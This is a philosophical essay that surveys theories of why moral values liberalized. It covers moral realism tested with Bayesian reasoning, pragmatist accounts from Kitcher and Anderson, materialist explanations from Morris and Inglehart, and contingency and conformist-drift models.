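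Arvan starts from Nathan Cofnas's reply to Huemer, which explains liberalization by self-interest and growing empathy, without appealing to moral truth. He agrees that this explanation defeats the argument for Huemer's kind of realism but thinks it supports his own kind. Oppressed people have a long-term interest in equal treatment, and by resisting they can make refusing it harmful to their oppressors.

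Several theories give this idea more detail. David Gauthier argues that markets harm other people, for example through pollution, so rational individuals will want joint rules to limit those harms, and others will freely accept only rules that treat them fairly. Peter Vanderschraaf applied models of learning to several bargaining problems and found that the conventions that evolved clustered around equal division. Arvan argues that because the future is so uncertain, a prudent person should avoid the risk of disaster that comes with wronging others. He thinks researchers could test these theories against the historical record because each relies on its own mechanism.

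The theory gives awkward results for people who oppress others and get away with it. Arvan concedes that some kings, tyrants and slaveholders may benefit from an illiberal system all their lives, which raises the question of whether moral rules apply to everyone. Most realists want to say that even the successful slaveholder acted wrongly. The theory also leads us to expect concessions to those who can resist, and animals cannot. Arvan could point out that many people's goals include animal welfare, but then sympathy explains the laws that protect animals much more than bargaining does.

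Even if Hopster agreed with Luco or Arvan about every event in the history of abolition, they would still disagree about whether facts about well-being or people's interests are moral facts, and learning more about the eighteenth century would not settle that disagreement.

### Hanson's predictions

Hanson starts from Huemer's theory and asks what history should look like if societies were learning a moral truth. He assumes that people are rational in the Bayesian sense, meaning that they assign probabilities to their beliefs and revise them by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. He derives three predictions.

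If moral progress is the discovery of moral truth, moral beliefs should change fastest when people are getting the most relevant information, whether from experience or from careful thought. Huemer says that liberalization has accelerated over the last two centuries, so he needs a reason to think that people learned unusually much in that time. They may have, since far more people could read, and former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano published accounts of what had been done to them. But the main arguments for impartial concern were ancient, so the acceleration is easier to explain as learning about the victims than as new insight into moral principles.

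Hanson also predicts that moral learning should be worldwide. People who know that foreigners hold different moral views should treat those views as evidence, and should usually learn more from them than from private reflection. Learning could then explain changes in the world's average opinion but not much of the difference between countries at any one time. But those differences are large, and Hanson finds that they closely follow national wealth. Huemer can reply that bias stops people learning from foreigners, as it does in science. In a 2012 Gallup poll, 46 per cent of Americans held a creationist view of human origins, long after biologists everywhere had rejected it. The reply is fair, but it means that something other than moral truth explains why countries differ. Hanson asks why wealth, if it explains those differences, should not explain the whole trend.

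Hanson's remaining prediction is that rational learners should be unable to predict how their own beliefs will change. Anyone who expects to be more confident of a claim next year already has a reason to be more confident now. He therefore argues that a rational learner's beliefs should follow a random walk, whereas Huemer describes a steady trend.

A small calculation shows how far this objection reaches. Suppose a woman in a slaveholding society gives a probability of 0.20 to the claim that slavery is wrong. She then receives a piece of evidence of a kind that points the right way 60 per cent of the time. If it suggests that slavery is wrong, her new probability is

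(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.12 / 0.44 = 0.273.

If it suggests that slavery is not wrong, her new probability is

(0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.08 / 0.56 = 0.143.

Before seeing the evidence, she gives the first result a probability of 0.44 and the second 0.56, so the belief she expects to end up with is

0.44 × 0.273 + 0.56 × 0.143 = 0.20.

This is where she started. But if slavery really is wrong, the evidence will say so 60 per cent of the time, and her average new belief will be

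0.60 × 0.273 + 0.40 × 0.143 = 0.221.

She cannot foresee this rise, because she does not know that the claim is true. But the rises add up. If she receives fifty independent pieces of evidence and thirty of them support the claim, her probability reaches 0.935. In a large population of such people, each with different evidence, individual beliefs would fluctuate while the average climbed fairly smoothly. Huemer believes that liberalism is true, so he should expect to find a steady rise when he looks back, and the trend by itself does not refute his theory.

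A trend that people could foresee at the time is much harder to reconcile with rational learning. If the woman has good reason to think that in thirty years she will rightly put the probability at 0.90, she should put it close to 0.90 today. South Korean opinion on filial duty may be a modern case. Once surveys had shown support falling for several years, anyone who saw the decline as moral learning and expected it to continue should have changed their mind about the duty at once. Hanson does not show that people in 1750 could have foreseen the end of slavery, so the objection remains unproven for the older changes.

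Huemer thinks people can move only a short distance from their culture at a time, so his reformers are not ideal learners. If the evidence justifies giving a moral claim a probability of 0.90, but each year people close only a tenth of the gap between their belief and that figure, then people who start at 0.20 reach 0.27 after one year and 0.66 after ten. An observer could predict this rise from the beginning, even though people are responding to good evidence throughout. But people adjusting just as slowly to greater wealth, or to the opinions of a powerful class, would produce the same curve, so the curve alone does not favor Huemer's explanation.

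## Moral progress as problem-solving without moral truths

A society can respond to good reasons even if there are no moral truths to discover. If a practice causes trouble, that is a reason to change it. The change is reason-tracking if people made it because of the trouble and would otherwise have left the practice alone. Many philosophers who take this view are pragmatists, who judge ideas by how well they work.

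### Morality as a technology

In *Précis of The Ethical Project*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (2012) describes morality as a social technology that people invented so that they could live together. He argues that our pre-human ancestors could form groups because they were capable of altruism, meaning that they adjusted their wishes to those they saw in others without expecting to gain by it. But this capacity was limited. Chimpanzees and bonobos, whose groups he thinks resemble those of early hominids, often ignore one another's wishes when food is at stake, and then spend a long time restoring peace by grooming. Kitcher calls such lapses *altruism failures*.

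Humans learned to stop themselves from doing things that would cause trouble, at first mainly out of fear. Kitcher thinks the earliest rules told people to share and not to start fights, and that small bands worked them out together. He also describes how concern might have spread to outsiders. A band that wants everyone to have enough will divide up its work and store food. It can then gain by trading with a neighboring band, and trade requires some protection for strangers. He offers this only as a possible history, because little evidence survives.

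If morality is a technology, it improves by doing its job better or by solving problems that earlier solutions created. Kitcher compares it to transport. Motor vehicles let people travel faster, and then created a need for traffic signals, driver training and insurance. Each of these was progress *from* a problem rather than *towards* an ideal transport system. Kitcher therefore defines moral truth in terms of progress, so that a moral claim is true if people would keep it however much further progress they made. He expects a few vague generalizations to qualify, such as that starting violence is wrong. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, doubt that moral progress is likely to continue for as long as this definition requires.

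Kitcher's main evidence against moral discovery is the story of John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker. When Woolman's employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman, he did so but felt uneasy, and over the following months he discussed his doubts with other Quakers and with defenders of slavery. Thousands of his contemporaries did similar things untroubled, and Kitcher finds no plausible account in which Woolman detected something they missed. He contrasts Woolman with Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays when he saw a screen glow.

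Huemer could answer that the unease was itself a moral perception, which Woolman then checked by argument. Kitcher replies that people feel uneasy about all sorts of things, and that Woolman could not tell from the feeling alone whether to trust it. This shows that Woolman needed the discussion, but he might still have discovered a truth through it.

Kitcher sets conditions for good moral discussion. It should represent everyone the decision affects, including future people. Participants should have no false beliefs about the world, what others want or what a proposal would do to them, and he counts appeals to a god's will as false beliefs. They should also be willing to change their wishes in response to other people's. Where wishes still conflict, they should consider how others would judge the conflict, and how still others would view those judgements. In a dispute over filial duty, a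 Korean daughter would think about her father's need for support, what he considers fair to ask of her, and how other parents and children would see them both. If people still can't agree, Kitcher would let groups try different answers in what John Stuart Mill called "experiments of living".

In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher turned these conditions into a method with eleven principles, which Kellogg lists in his review, *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"* (2022). Inquiry should start when someone resents what the accepted morality permits and the complaint is urgent. A change is progressive if people would keep it through an endless series of justified solutions to moral problems.

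One commentator in the book objects that much moral progress came from struggles for power and very little from conversation. The campaign for women's suffrage supports this objection. Virginia Minor tried to register to vote in St Louis in 1872, and after officials refused, the nine male judges of the Supreme Court declined to read the Fourteenth Amendment as giving women the vote. Kitcher regards such exclusions as correctable errors and thinks progress would have been faster with his method. But a method that nobody followed can't explain the progress that occurred. He has to say that badly flawed conversations were enough, as he does about Woolman's conversations, which took place without the slaves.

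### How power biases moral judgement

Elizabeth Anderson (2015) better explains why conversation so often failed. She regards moral principles as tools for settling conflicts, and argues that social power biases how people understand them. She finds that appeals to the Golden Rule were largely ineffective against this bias in the American debate over slavery.

Power has this effect because a powerful person can usually get his way without giving reasons. Buchanan and Powell, who draw on Anderson's work, suggest that people may need to answer one another's claims as equals to form justified moral beliefs. A landlord who never has to answer his tenants can misjudge what they need for years without anything in his daily life correcting him. The tenants may seem content only because it is dangerous to complain, and he has a financial motive to believe they are content.

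A rent strike shows the landlord that his tenants are discontented, and he has to deal with them because ignoring them now costs him money. To organize the strike, the tenants must also plan, keep promises to one another and state a case, which is evidence against any belief that they can't do these things. But pressure can succeed without correcting a bias. The landlord may lower the rent only because he can't collect it, and raise it again as soon as he can. A change that outlasts the pressure is therefore better evidence that he has learned something.

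People who hold power also protest, as white Southerners did against school integration in the 1950s and 1960s. If power is the source of the bias, such protest protects the bias instead of removing it. Anderson's account therefore requires some way to tell who holds power over whom. That was easy in the segregated South but can be harder when each side says that the other dominates it.

Anderson's other method is to test a new practice by living under it. The Prindle Institute's *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018) compares this approach to scientific inquiry, and Anderson has applied it to the abolition of slavery. Women's work in the First World War is a simpler example. Some opponents of women's suffrage had said that women were too delicate for it. Kellogg notes that women undercut the claim that they were too fragile or mentally unfit when they entered the American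 workforce in large numbers towards the end of the war. Sauer adds that such experiments can show people workable alternatives to norms they thought were inevitable.

An experiment can refute a prediction, but people may disagree about whether its results are good. A man who believed women belonged at home could watch them run a factory efficiently and still think something valuable had been lost.

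### Security and concern for outsiders

Buchanan and Powell try to explain why people are open to this kind of correction at some times and not at others. Their theory concerns inclusive moralities, which reject limits on moral standing based on race, nation, species or other group membership. They start with water fleas. Some species grow spines and a helmet, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing. Armour slows a flea and uses energy, so growing it in safe water would be wasteful.

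On their theory, people likewise become hostile to outsiders if they grow up among signs that other groups are dangerous, such as violence, infectious disease or competition for scarce resources. But hostility also prevents trade, marriage and alliances with neighbours, so natural selection would have favoured people who could respond either way. Buchanan and Powell compare this capacity to a dial that moves between exclusion and inclusion, and they reject the common claim that evolution "hard-wired" humans for tribalism.

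Security only makes an inclusive morality possible. People also need some incentive to cooperate with strangers, which markets provide, and they need to reflect on their rules and revise them. A change could therefore depend on security and still track reasons, since it would not have happened without the reasons either. This resembles the realist's suggestion that prosperity improves judgement by freeing people from fear, but it does not require any moral truths.

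The evidence for the theory is suggestive. Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill found that people in places with more infectious disease tend to favour their own group more strongly, though such places differ in many other ways. Joseph Henrich and colleagues used a game in which one player offers a stranger a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the stranger rejects the offer. Players from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly. This fits the theory, but it concerns markets more than threats, and people can deal fairly in business without believing that everyone has equal standing.

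The theory also predicts that moral progress will reverse, with concern for outsiders shrinking, when security fails or when enough people wrongly believe that it has. Buchanan and Powell think false alarms are common because early humans who mistook a dangerous stranger for a harmless one could die, while those who made the opposite mistake lost only a chance to cooperate. Political leaders can exploit this tendency. Nazi propaganda portrayed Jews as plague-carrying rats, and propaganda before the Rwandan genocide called Tutsis cockroaches. A manual for teachers in Nazi Germany told them to teach the Golden Rule but to explain that it applied only to "racial comrades". A pupil who accepted this could apply the rule consistently and still exclude Jews, which is a serious problem for the view that consistency reasoning alone will widen the moral circle.

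This prediction is hard to test, because people who persecute a group nearly always call it dangerous. Some may believe the claim, while others may want an excuse to persecute victims they have already chosen. Buchanan and Powell also allow that old norms can outlast the conditions that produced them, as in the honour culture of the American South, which some researchers trace to settlers who herded livestock in lawless regions and needed a reputation for violence to deter thieves. With both allowances, the theory can accommodate a sudden reversal or a long delay. Buchanan and Powell reply that philosophers no longer treat falsifiability as the gold standard, and ask how much the theory explains. A stronger test would measure how threatened people felt before a reversal began, and compare places where fear rose with places where it did not.

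### When the standard changes too

Kitcher and Anderson count a change as an improvement if it solves a problem, but people can change their minds about what the problem is. Under an early form of the *lex talionis*, the law of like for like, if a man killed another man's child, the authorities put the killer's own child to death. Later law punished the killer instead. This is an obvious improvement to anyone who thinks only the guilty should suffer. But a father who thought justice meant an equal loss for the other family might have found the new law inadequate. Progress in transport seldom raises this difficulty, because travellers wanted to arrive sooner both before and after the motor car. If we judge every moral change by the standard that came with it, we face the hindsight problem again.

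Kitcher can reply that morality has kept its original function of remedying altruism failures. The old law had a child killed without regard for the child's wishes, so the new one was better by that standard. But he also thinks that morality has acquired a further function, enabling people to develop their talents, and that the two can conflict because nurturing the talented tends to produce inequality. He would give priority to the original function and aim for everyone to have an equal chance of a worthwhile life. He admits that this is a moral proposal, and that his account of progress is incomplete without one.

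Buchanan (2012), in *The Open-ended Normativity of the Ethical*, doubts that even morality's original job is a fixed standard, because remedying altruism failures is different from reducing the conflict they cause. Suppose a ruling class ends the feuds in its territory by hanging anyone who makes trouble. People no longer fight or spend days making peace, but the rulers care as little as before about what the peasants want. If morality's job was to reduce conflict, the hangings were progress. Kitcher says such regimes treat only the symptoms. Buchanan answers that this assumes everyone's wishes matter for their own sake, which looks like a moral commitment and not the non-moral starting point Kitcher promised.

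Kitcher believes that the two jobs coincided in early bands, where every adult could threaten to stop cooperating. Buchanan points out that many premodern societies treat women as inferior, so equality may never have included everyone. Even if equality did include everyone, it ended thousands of years ago. Once a ruling class can easily suppress complaints, the original problem gives it no reason to listen to them. Like Hopster, a pragmatist therefore has to explain why coercion stopped working, or why people came to object to it even where it worked.

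Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging the process of change, so that we need not assume the result is good. If people changed a norm because they had removed a bias or tried out an alternative, we have some reason to think the new norm is better. Nicholas Smyth takes a similar view in an argument summarized in *Vindicating Moral Progress?* on the Blog of the APA. He argues that we expect secure, educated and well-connected people to make more progress in mathematics and science, so it would be odd if the opposite conditions were better for moral judgement. Judging the process distinguishes learning from a random walk, which can reach the same values without anyone removing a bias.

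The eugenics movement is a hard test for this reply, because its supporters also thought they were solving a problem. They believed people with inferior genes were having too many children, and that the resulting crime and poverty would eventually destroy civilization. Many of them wanted to prevent such people from reproducing, by force if necessary, and modelled the policy on public health measures against epidemics. Sterilization harmed the people subjected to it and was supposed to benefit the rest of society. Anderson and Kitcher can condemn this without appealing to moral truth, because the eugenicists were wrong about heredity and gave their victims no say.

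But suppose the eugenicists had been right about the biology, and sterilization had saved other people a lot of money. The main remaining objection would be that nobody had listened to the victims. A eugenicist could hold a calm, well-informed discussion among the "fit" and conclude that the policy had worked. To reject his conclusion, we have to say that the victims' interests count too, which he denies. The requirement to include everyone is part of the inclusive morality whose growth we are trying to assess, so it can't serve as a neutral test of whether that growth was progress.

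Kitcher replies that anyone who excludes some people has to say where the line falls and how a shared morality could continue on those terms, which he thinks is very hard. This is a fair challenge, but many societies have lasted for centuries with such lines in place. Anderson could add that the victims of a policy often know most about its effects. That is a good reason to consult them, but a government can consult people just to control them more efficiently.

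A more modest reply is that moral standards rarely change completely. Sauer argues that people in different cultures and periods already share many basic values, and the Blog of the APA cites research by Oliver Curry and colleagues suggesting that norms of caring for family, returning favours and dividing resources fairly are extremely widespread. Someone from almost any society could use these values to recognize the end of a famine as an improvement. The values are less helpful on other questions, such as whether society should accept homosexuality. In a 2020 Pew Research Center study, 94 per cent of respondents in Sweden but only 7 per cent in Nigeria said that it should. A pragmatist who thinks the Swedes have made progress has to base that judgment on how people in each country reached their views, and can ask whether gay Nigerians, who risk mob violence and long prison sentences, have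 been free to argue with the majority.

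## Values as products of material conditions

Hopster and the pragmatists both have to explain why coercion stopped working after serving empires and slave plantations well. Materialists answer that the economy changed and values changed to suit it. In *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), Marx argued that the way people produce their livelihood shapes their law, politics, religion and philosophy. When new productive forces outgrow the existing property relations, a period of revolution begins, and the old ideas sooner or later give way too. He warned against judging such a period by what people then believed they were doing, just as nobody judges a man by his opinion of himself. On this view, abolitionists' speeches are a poor guide to why slavery ended. The historian Eric Williams later gave a largely economic explanation of British abolition.

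### Energy and hierarchy

Ian Morris, an archaeologist and historian, developed a modern version of this idea in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He starts from energy capture, meaning all the energy people draw from their surroundings, including food, fuel and materials. A summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, gives about 5,000 kilocalories per person per day for the most successful foragers, 30,000 for the most successful farmers and over 230,000 for the industrial West by the 1970s. Neather's review, *Foragers, Farmers and Fossil Fuels*, gives 4,000 to 8,000 for foragers. The estimates are rough, but the increases are much larger than the uncertainty.

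Morris argues that more energy supports larger and denser populations, which need new forms of social organization. Societies then try out different values, and those whose values suit their organization tend to do better than their rivals. Foragers who dislike a domineering companion can camp elsewhere, and people who carry everything they own can't accumulate much. Farmers have to stay with their fields and divide up the work, so the farming societies that prosper and win wars are those whose members accept rank. Fossil fuels made muscle less important and gave an advantage to societies that encouraged individual initiative. Morris distinguishes three types of society:

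| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal violence | Some tolerance | Disapproval, though rulers may use force | Strong disapproval |
| Political hierarchy | Resistance, often by mockery | Acceptance as the natural order | Rejection, at least in theory |
| Inequality of wealth | Low | High, with slavery nearly everywhere | Mixed attitudes |
| Male authority over women | Mild | Strong, with close control of female sexuality | Growing rejection |

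The pattern for hierarchy is a problem for Huemer's view that the liberal trend is thousands of years old. If people had been slowly learning that hierarchy is wrong, the oldest societies should have been the furthest from liberal values, but foragers were closer to liberal values than farmers were. Huemer could say that farming gave landowners new motives for bias, but he would then be accepting that the economy explains much of the change in values.

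Morris's book includes responses from four critics. The classicist Richard Seaford argued that classical Athens, a farming society with a democracy, challenges the whole model. The historian Jonathan Spence found Morris's account bland and said it gave no sense of what living in any of these societies was like. Morris replied that all scholarship simplifies, and that the right amount depends on the problem. This is a fair answer to Spence, but it doesn't answer Seaford, because a counterexample counts against a general theory no matter how much the theory simplifies. Still, Athens is only a partial counterexample, because its democracy excluded women and slaves.

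Seaford also accused Morris of reading the values of modern capitalism into the past by assuming that competition and efficiency drive every cultural change. Morris dismissed the charge and said that common sense, "the ability to learn from experience", matters more than ideology (Pitetti, 2017, *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*). This reply gives reasons a role in value change, because people who change their values after learning from experience what works are responding to reasons, even if a historian can predict from their economy what they will learn.

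What works for a society may still be terrible for many of its members. A society organized like ancient Rome, for example, may last for centuries while its slaves suffer. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, another of the book's critics, distinguished the values people actually hold from those they ought to hold. In *Fueling Value Change*, Ranalli (2016) similarly objects that Morris confuses the kind of society most likely to win with the kind a person would want to belong to.

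Ranalli also doubts that the amount of energy a society captures explains its values. Morris treats trading cities such as Athens and Venice as farming societies that drew extra energy from trade and so developed modern values early. But Morris doesn't explain how importing spices would make Venetians more egalitarian. Ranalli suggests that a society of merchants rewards initiative, lets people rise in status and needs laws that bind the powerful, however much energy it captures. He also rejects Morris's claim that farming societies needed slavery, since many did without it.

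The evidence is stronger for farming than for fossil fuels. Farming began independently in several parts of the world, so if farmers in most of them developed steep hierarchies, farming probably favours hierarchy. The fossil-fuel economy began only once, in eighteenth-century northern Europe, and its first users colonized much of the world, so it is hard to separate the effects of coal from the effects of conquest and imitation. Some liberal changes also came too early for fossil fuels to explain. Munich's courts cut their use of torture sharply between 1650 and 1690, before anyone had built a practical steam engine.

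### Security and the demand for autonomy

In 1971 the political scientist Ronald Inglehart suggested that people's basic priorities reflect the conditions in which they grew up, a mechanism researchers can test with surveys. Inglehart (2007) explains in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values* that people who grow up feeling that survival is precarious prioritize economic and physical security, which he called materialist priorities. People who can take survival for granted care more about autonomy, self-expression and the quality of life, which he called postmaterialist priorities.

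Early surveys in six West European societies fitted the prediction. Inglehart reports that materialist priorities were overwhelmingly dominant among the oldest people, and that postmaterialist ones became more common with each younger cohort. A single survey can't rule out that people become more materialist as they age, so researchers have to follow the same cohorts over time. Inglehart says that evidence gathered since 1970 confirms a shift between generations.

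Christian Welzel, who worked with Inglehart, studies *emancipative values*, which centre on free choice and equal opportunities. *Emancipating Sexuality* (Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel 2015) explains their rise by a "utility ladder of freedoms". As people live longer and get more education, they face fewer threats and more opportunities, so freedom becomes more useful to them. The right to choose a career, for example, is very useful to a graduate in a city but of little use to a subsistence farmer's daughter whose village has only one kind of work. The explanation also has to cover sexual freedom, where religious norms held back change for longer. An earlier version by Alexander, Welzel and Inglehart (2013) draws on comparisons across countries, generations and time.

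*Variations and trends in cultural values across 105 countries, 1980 to 2020* (2020) reports that by July 2020 the World Values Survey and its European counterpart together had data from more than 638,000 respondents in 117 countries or territories. The final joint dataset for the seventh wave covers 100 societies, according to Democracy Digest. Studies of change need repeated surveys of the same country, and Hoffmann-Lange, in *The global development of value orientations, political support and democracy*, could use 89 countries that had taken part at least twice. The World Values Survey's eighth wave, which it dates to 2024–2026, is a useful test of Inglehart's theory because the pandemic and the inflation that followed made life less secure in many countries. If the theory is right, older people's basic priorities should have changed little, while people who grew up in those years should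 want security more than the cohort just before them.

His mechanism also implies that values change well after wealth does, and keep changing for decades after living standards stop rising. If a country becomes secure in 1960 and people keep the priorities they have formed by age 15, only adults under 35 will have the new priorities in 1980. By 2000 everyone under 55 will have them, and by 2020 everyone under 75.

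In *Testing Moral Progress*, Robin Hanson writes that when a nation's wealth makes an unusual jump, its values jump too, but he gives no figures and doesn't say how long the change in values takes. If it takes only a few years, adults must be changing their minds, and the gradual replacement of generations can't be the whole explanation.

Hanson reports that most researchers in the field think wealth causes the values more than the reverse. He argues that wealth usually causes the things that go with it. Rich countries have more roads and televisions mainly because they can afford them. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but values can also affect wealth. Ranalli thinks the egalitarian spirit of the Reformation and the Enlightenment helped bring about the industrial economy. Schooling might also raise both incomes and support for equality, in which case the two would rise together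 even if neither caused the other.

### Rich countries and rich people

Hanson observes that people in richer nations hold these values more strongly, but within a nation the people who hold them are no richer on average than their neighbours. Similarly, birth rates are much lower in rich societies, though rich and poor people within a society have about the same number of children.

The pattern counts against the idea that a person becomes liberal simply by having money, and suggests that the cause is something the whole society shares. Security may be partly shared, since a poor person in a rich country also benefits from clean water, hospitals and police. Buchanan and Powell's comparison with water fleas fits too, because in their theory the signs of danger that matter come from a child's surroundings as well as the family's income. Inglehart's theory still predicts some difference within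 countries, because some children grow up much more securely than others. But present income is a poor measure of childhood security, so Hanson's observation doesn't refute the theory.

Hanson's preferred explanation is that people in industrial societies are returning to the values of foragers. He thinks fear helped turn foragers into farmers who accepted strict rules, and that wealth has since reduced that fear. This would explain why Morris's foragers and fossil-fuel users resemble each other. Hanson says readers can accept that wealth changes values without accepting this explanation.

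Persuasion could also produce this pattern. In a country with schools, newspapers and free debate, a good argument can reach rich and poor alike, so individual wealth would again make little difference. Based on Hanson's evidence, the cause probably works at the level of societies, and arguments may or may not be part of it.

### The plough

Material conditions can also affect values long after those conditions have disappeared. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested the idea that plough farming made societies less equal between the sexes. Ploughing takes considerable upper-body strength, which gave men an advantage, whereas women could more easily farm with a hoe. Where men did most of the farming, people may have come to think that women naturally belonged at home.

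Alesina and colleagues found that descendants of plough-using societies have less equal attitudes to women today, and that fewer women in these groups take part in paid work, politics and business. They found the same pattern when comparing countries, districts within a country, and ethnic groups within a district.

Societies that already favoured men may have been quicker to adopt the plough, so Alesina and colleagues used differences in soil and climate. Some places suit crops that gain a lot from ploughing, such as wheat, and others suit crops that gain little, such as millet. People's views about women did not determine which crops would grow well, so if places suited to plough crops have less equal attitudes today, the plough is a likely cause. The method works only if soil and climate have no other important effect on gender roles, which is hard to guarantee because good wheat land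 may also have encouraged large estates or stronger states.

Among children of immigrants born and raised in the same country, in Europe or the United States, those whose ancestors used the plough also have less equal beliefs about gender roles. A woman working in a Chicago office will never plough a field, so the old division of labour gives her family no reason to expect her to stay at home. The belief has outlasted whatever reason it once had, which shows that the economy of the day can't determine values alone. Morris admits this when he says that fossil-fuel societies inherited many farming values. Alesina and colleagues add that history is only one influence among several.

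### Producing a belief or removing an obstacle

Even if rising wealth caused most of liberalization, reasons could still have been part of how it did so. A physical cause can make perception more accurate or less accurate. Spectacles help a man read a sign that is there, whereas enough alcohol may make him see two signs when there is only one.

A material condition *produces* a belief if it leads people to hold the belief whether or not there is good reason for it. Slate Star Codex's dialogue *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) uses clothing as an example. One speaker suggests that fashions changed because wealth made display less impressive, so people began to show their status by not showing off, and not because anyone discovered the objectively correct clothes. Another speaker replies that morality may have changed with wealth in the same way.

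A condition *removes an obstacle* if a good reason already existed but something such as fear, hunger or illiteracy kept people from recognizing it or acting on it. World Values Survey researchers hold a similar view. They think everyone wants free choice and autonomy, but that people who grow up unsure of survival put security first. This explains why secure people demand freedom for themselves. It doesn't explain why they grant it to others, since a man can want his own freedom and still deny it to his wife.

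Economic change can also change people's reasons for holding a value. When ploughing took muscle, a family had a practical reason to send its sons to do it, and the tractor removed that reason. A family that then changed its view of women's work would have a reason for doing so, although its grandparents had not been mistaken about ploughing. This defence of earlier views is much weaker for slavery, because a Roman slave had as much reason to object to being owned as a slave in Jamaica did.

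Researchers could try to separate these possibilities by comparing people who are equally secure but have heard different arguments. If security produces liberal attitudes directly, hearing the case for equality should make little difference. If security removes an obstacle to accepting that case, the case should persuade secure people much more often than frightened ones, and security without the arguments should have much less effect. An experiment with volunteers could test this only over weeks, whereas the historical changes took generations. Historians would therefore also need to find places that became rich at similar times but had very different access to the arguments.

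The World Values Survey offers another clue because it measures whether people think divorce, homosexuality and taking bribes can be justified. If wealth merely made people more permissive, acceptance of all three should rise together. If acceptance rose only for conduct that harms nobody, that would fit the obstacle account better, though secure people might also just dislike being cheated.

If the obstacle account is right, there should also be some dissent before conditions improve, because a few people will see past almost any obstacle. Ranalli finds many examples in farming societies, including peasant revolts and the Essenes, an egalitarian Jewish sect. But he thinks the desire to dominate recurs as reliably as resistance to it. Aspiring aristocrats in a modern democracy could therefore claim that prosperity has hidden a truth about rank that farmers could see.

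Answering them requires evidence that insecurity distorts judgement, and that evidence can't come from the liberal conclusions in dispute. Questions with known answers would provide better evidence. If frightened people consistently overestimate how many crimes foreigners commit, and do so less once they feel safe, there is some reason to trust their judgement more when they are secure. Wealth might also cause errors. People who can pay for care may underestimate how much others depend on their families, in which case this error would explain some of the decline in South Korean support for filial duty.

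## Values as products of contingency, fashion and cultural drift

Material conditions may rule out some values but leave several that would work, so something else must determine which ones people hold. Writers who doubt that it was good reasons tend to conflate three claims. The first is that values are *contingent*, meaning they could easily have turned out otherwise had particular people or events been different. The second is that values are fashions, which people copy from whoever is popular or admired, whatever the values' merit. The third is Robin Hanson's theory of *cultural drift*. He thinks selection between cultures once kept shared norms adaptive, meaning they helped the groups that held them survive and grow, but that it no longer does.

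### Contingent values

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that if history ran again, quite different values might prevail and last. In general form the argument goes:

1. At some times several moral outlooks compete, and a society could live by any of them.
2. Which one wins can depend on a battle or a ruler's choice rather than on its merits.
3. The winners teach their outlook in schools, write it into law and keep its rivals out of power.
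4. So an outlook that won by luck can last for centuries.

MacAskill's longest example is slavery, which he thinks might still exist if not for the early abolitionists. Another is ancient China, whose warring states had many rival schools of thought before 221 BC. Confucians taught that people owe most to their parents and rulers, Mohists wanted equal concern for everyone, and Legalists wanted harsh laws and a strong state. The state of Qin, which followed Legalist advice, conquered the others and suppressed competing schools, but its dynasty fell within fifteen years. The Han emperors then gave Confucianism official backing, and with interruptions it shaped the education of Chinese officials until the early twentieth century. The filial duty that many South Koreans now reject belongs to the same tradition. Ian Morris could reply that a farming empire would have adopted some doctrine of rank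 whichever school won, but it is less clear that farming required people to put their parents so far ahead of strangers.

Attitudes to eating meat may also depend on where industrialization began. It began in Britain, and the countries that industrialized early were all used to eating meat. A large minority of Indians are vegetarian, mostly for religious reasons, compared with a few per cent of people in Britain. If industrialization had begun in India, people in rich countries might now think it shameful to kill animals for food, and factory farming might be rare. But people in many countries have eaten more meat as they became richer, so wealth might have weakened India's vegetarian norm too.

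MacAskill multiplies three quantities to judge how much an outcome matters in the long run: its average value, how long it lasts, and its contingency, which depends on how soon it would have happened anyway. In his review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) thinks the contingency of moral change is low because many people had the same ideas about the rights of women, gay people and animals at around the same time. If Singer had not published *Animal Liberation* in 1975, others would probably have come up with its ideas within decades. Plant adds that even if the abolitionists ended slavery 300 years early, that is short compared with the million years MacAskill wants to influence.

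However, 300 years is the whole period in question for anyone asking why values changed between 1700 and today. The timing is also weaker evidence than Plant suggests. Jeroen Hopster pointed out that movements for equal rights borrowed from one another, and a dozen movements that copied the same earlier movement are closer to one independent case than to twelve.

### A model of conformist copying

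People often adopt a norm because most others have it. Suppose that two norms, A and B, compete in a large population, and that a fraction *x* of people hold A. In each round everyone looks at three people at random and adopts whichever norm most of the three hold. The new share of people who hold A is the chance that at least two of the three hold it:

*x′ = x³ + 3x²(1 − x) = 3x² − 2x³*.

If norm A starts with 52 per cent, it has 53 per cent after one round, 60 after four, 90 after eight and 99.8 after ten. If it starts with 48 per cent, it falls to 0.2 per cent after ten rounds. In both cases almost everyone ends up agreeing, although nothing in the model makes either norm better. This result depends on people favouring the majority. If each person copied one random person instead, A's share would stay the same on average and change only by chance, which is neutral drift.

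Prestige can affect which practices a majority adopts. Hanson suggests in *Culture-Oriented History* that people probably first chose whom to imitate by status. If everyone watches the same few prominent people, those few can raise support for a practice from 48 per cent to 52. In Ivan's interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson similarly says he thinks other countries became more liberal largely because the most successful ones were liberal and they feared being left behind. They had a good reason to liberalize if liberal norms had caused that success, but were merely following fashion if the norms only happened to accompany it. Competition for status can also drive people away from a popular practice, as when gentlemen gave up duelling after men of lower rank took it up.

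People do seem to make some cultural choices by copying others without regard to merit. In *Random drift and culture change*, Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004) found that a simple model of random copying could explain how often different variants appeared among first names, ancient pottery and applications for technology patents, and they concluded that such choices are often "value-neutral". But parents lose little by choosing one name over another, whereas slaves and disenfranchised women lose a great deal under the wrong norm and have a motive to argue against it.

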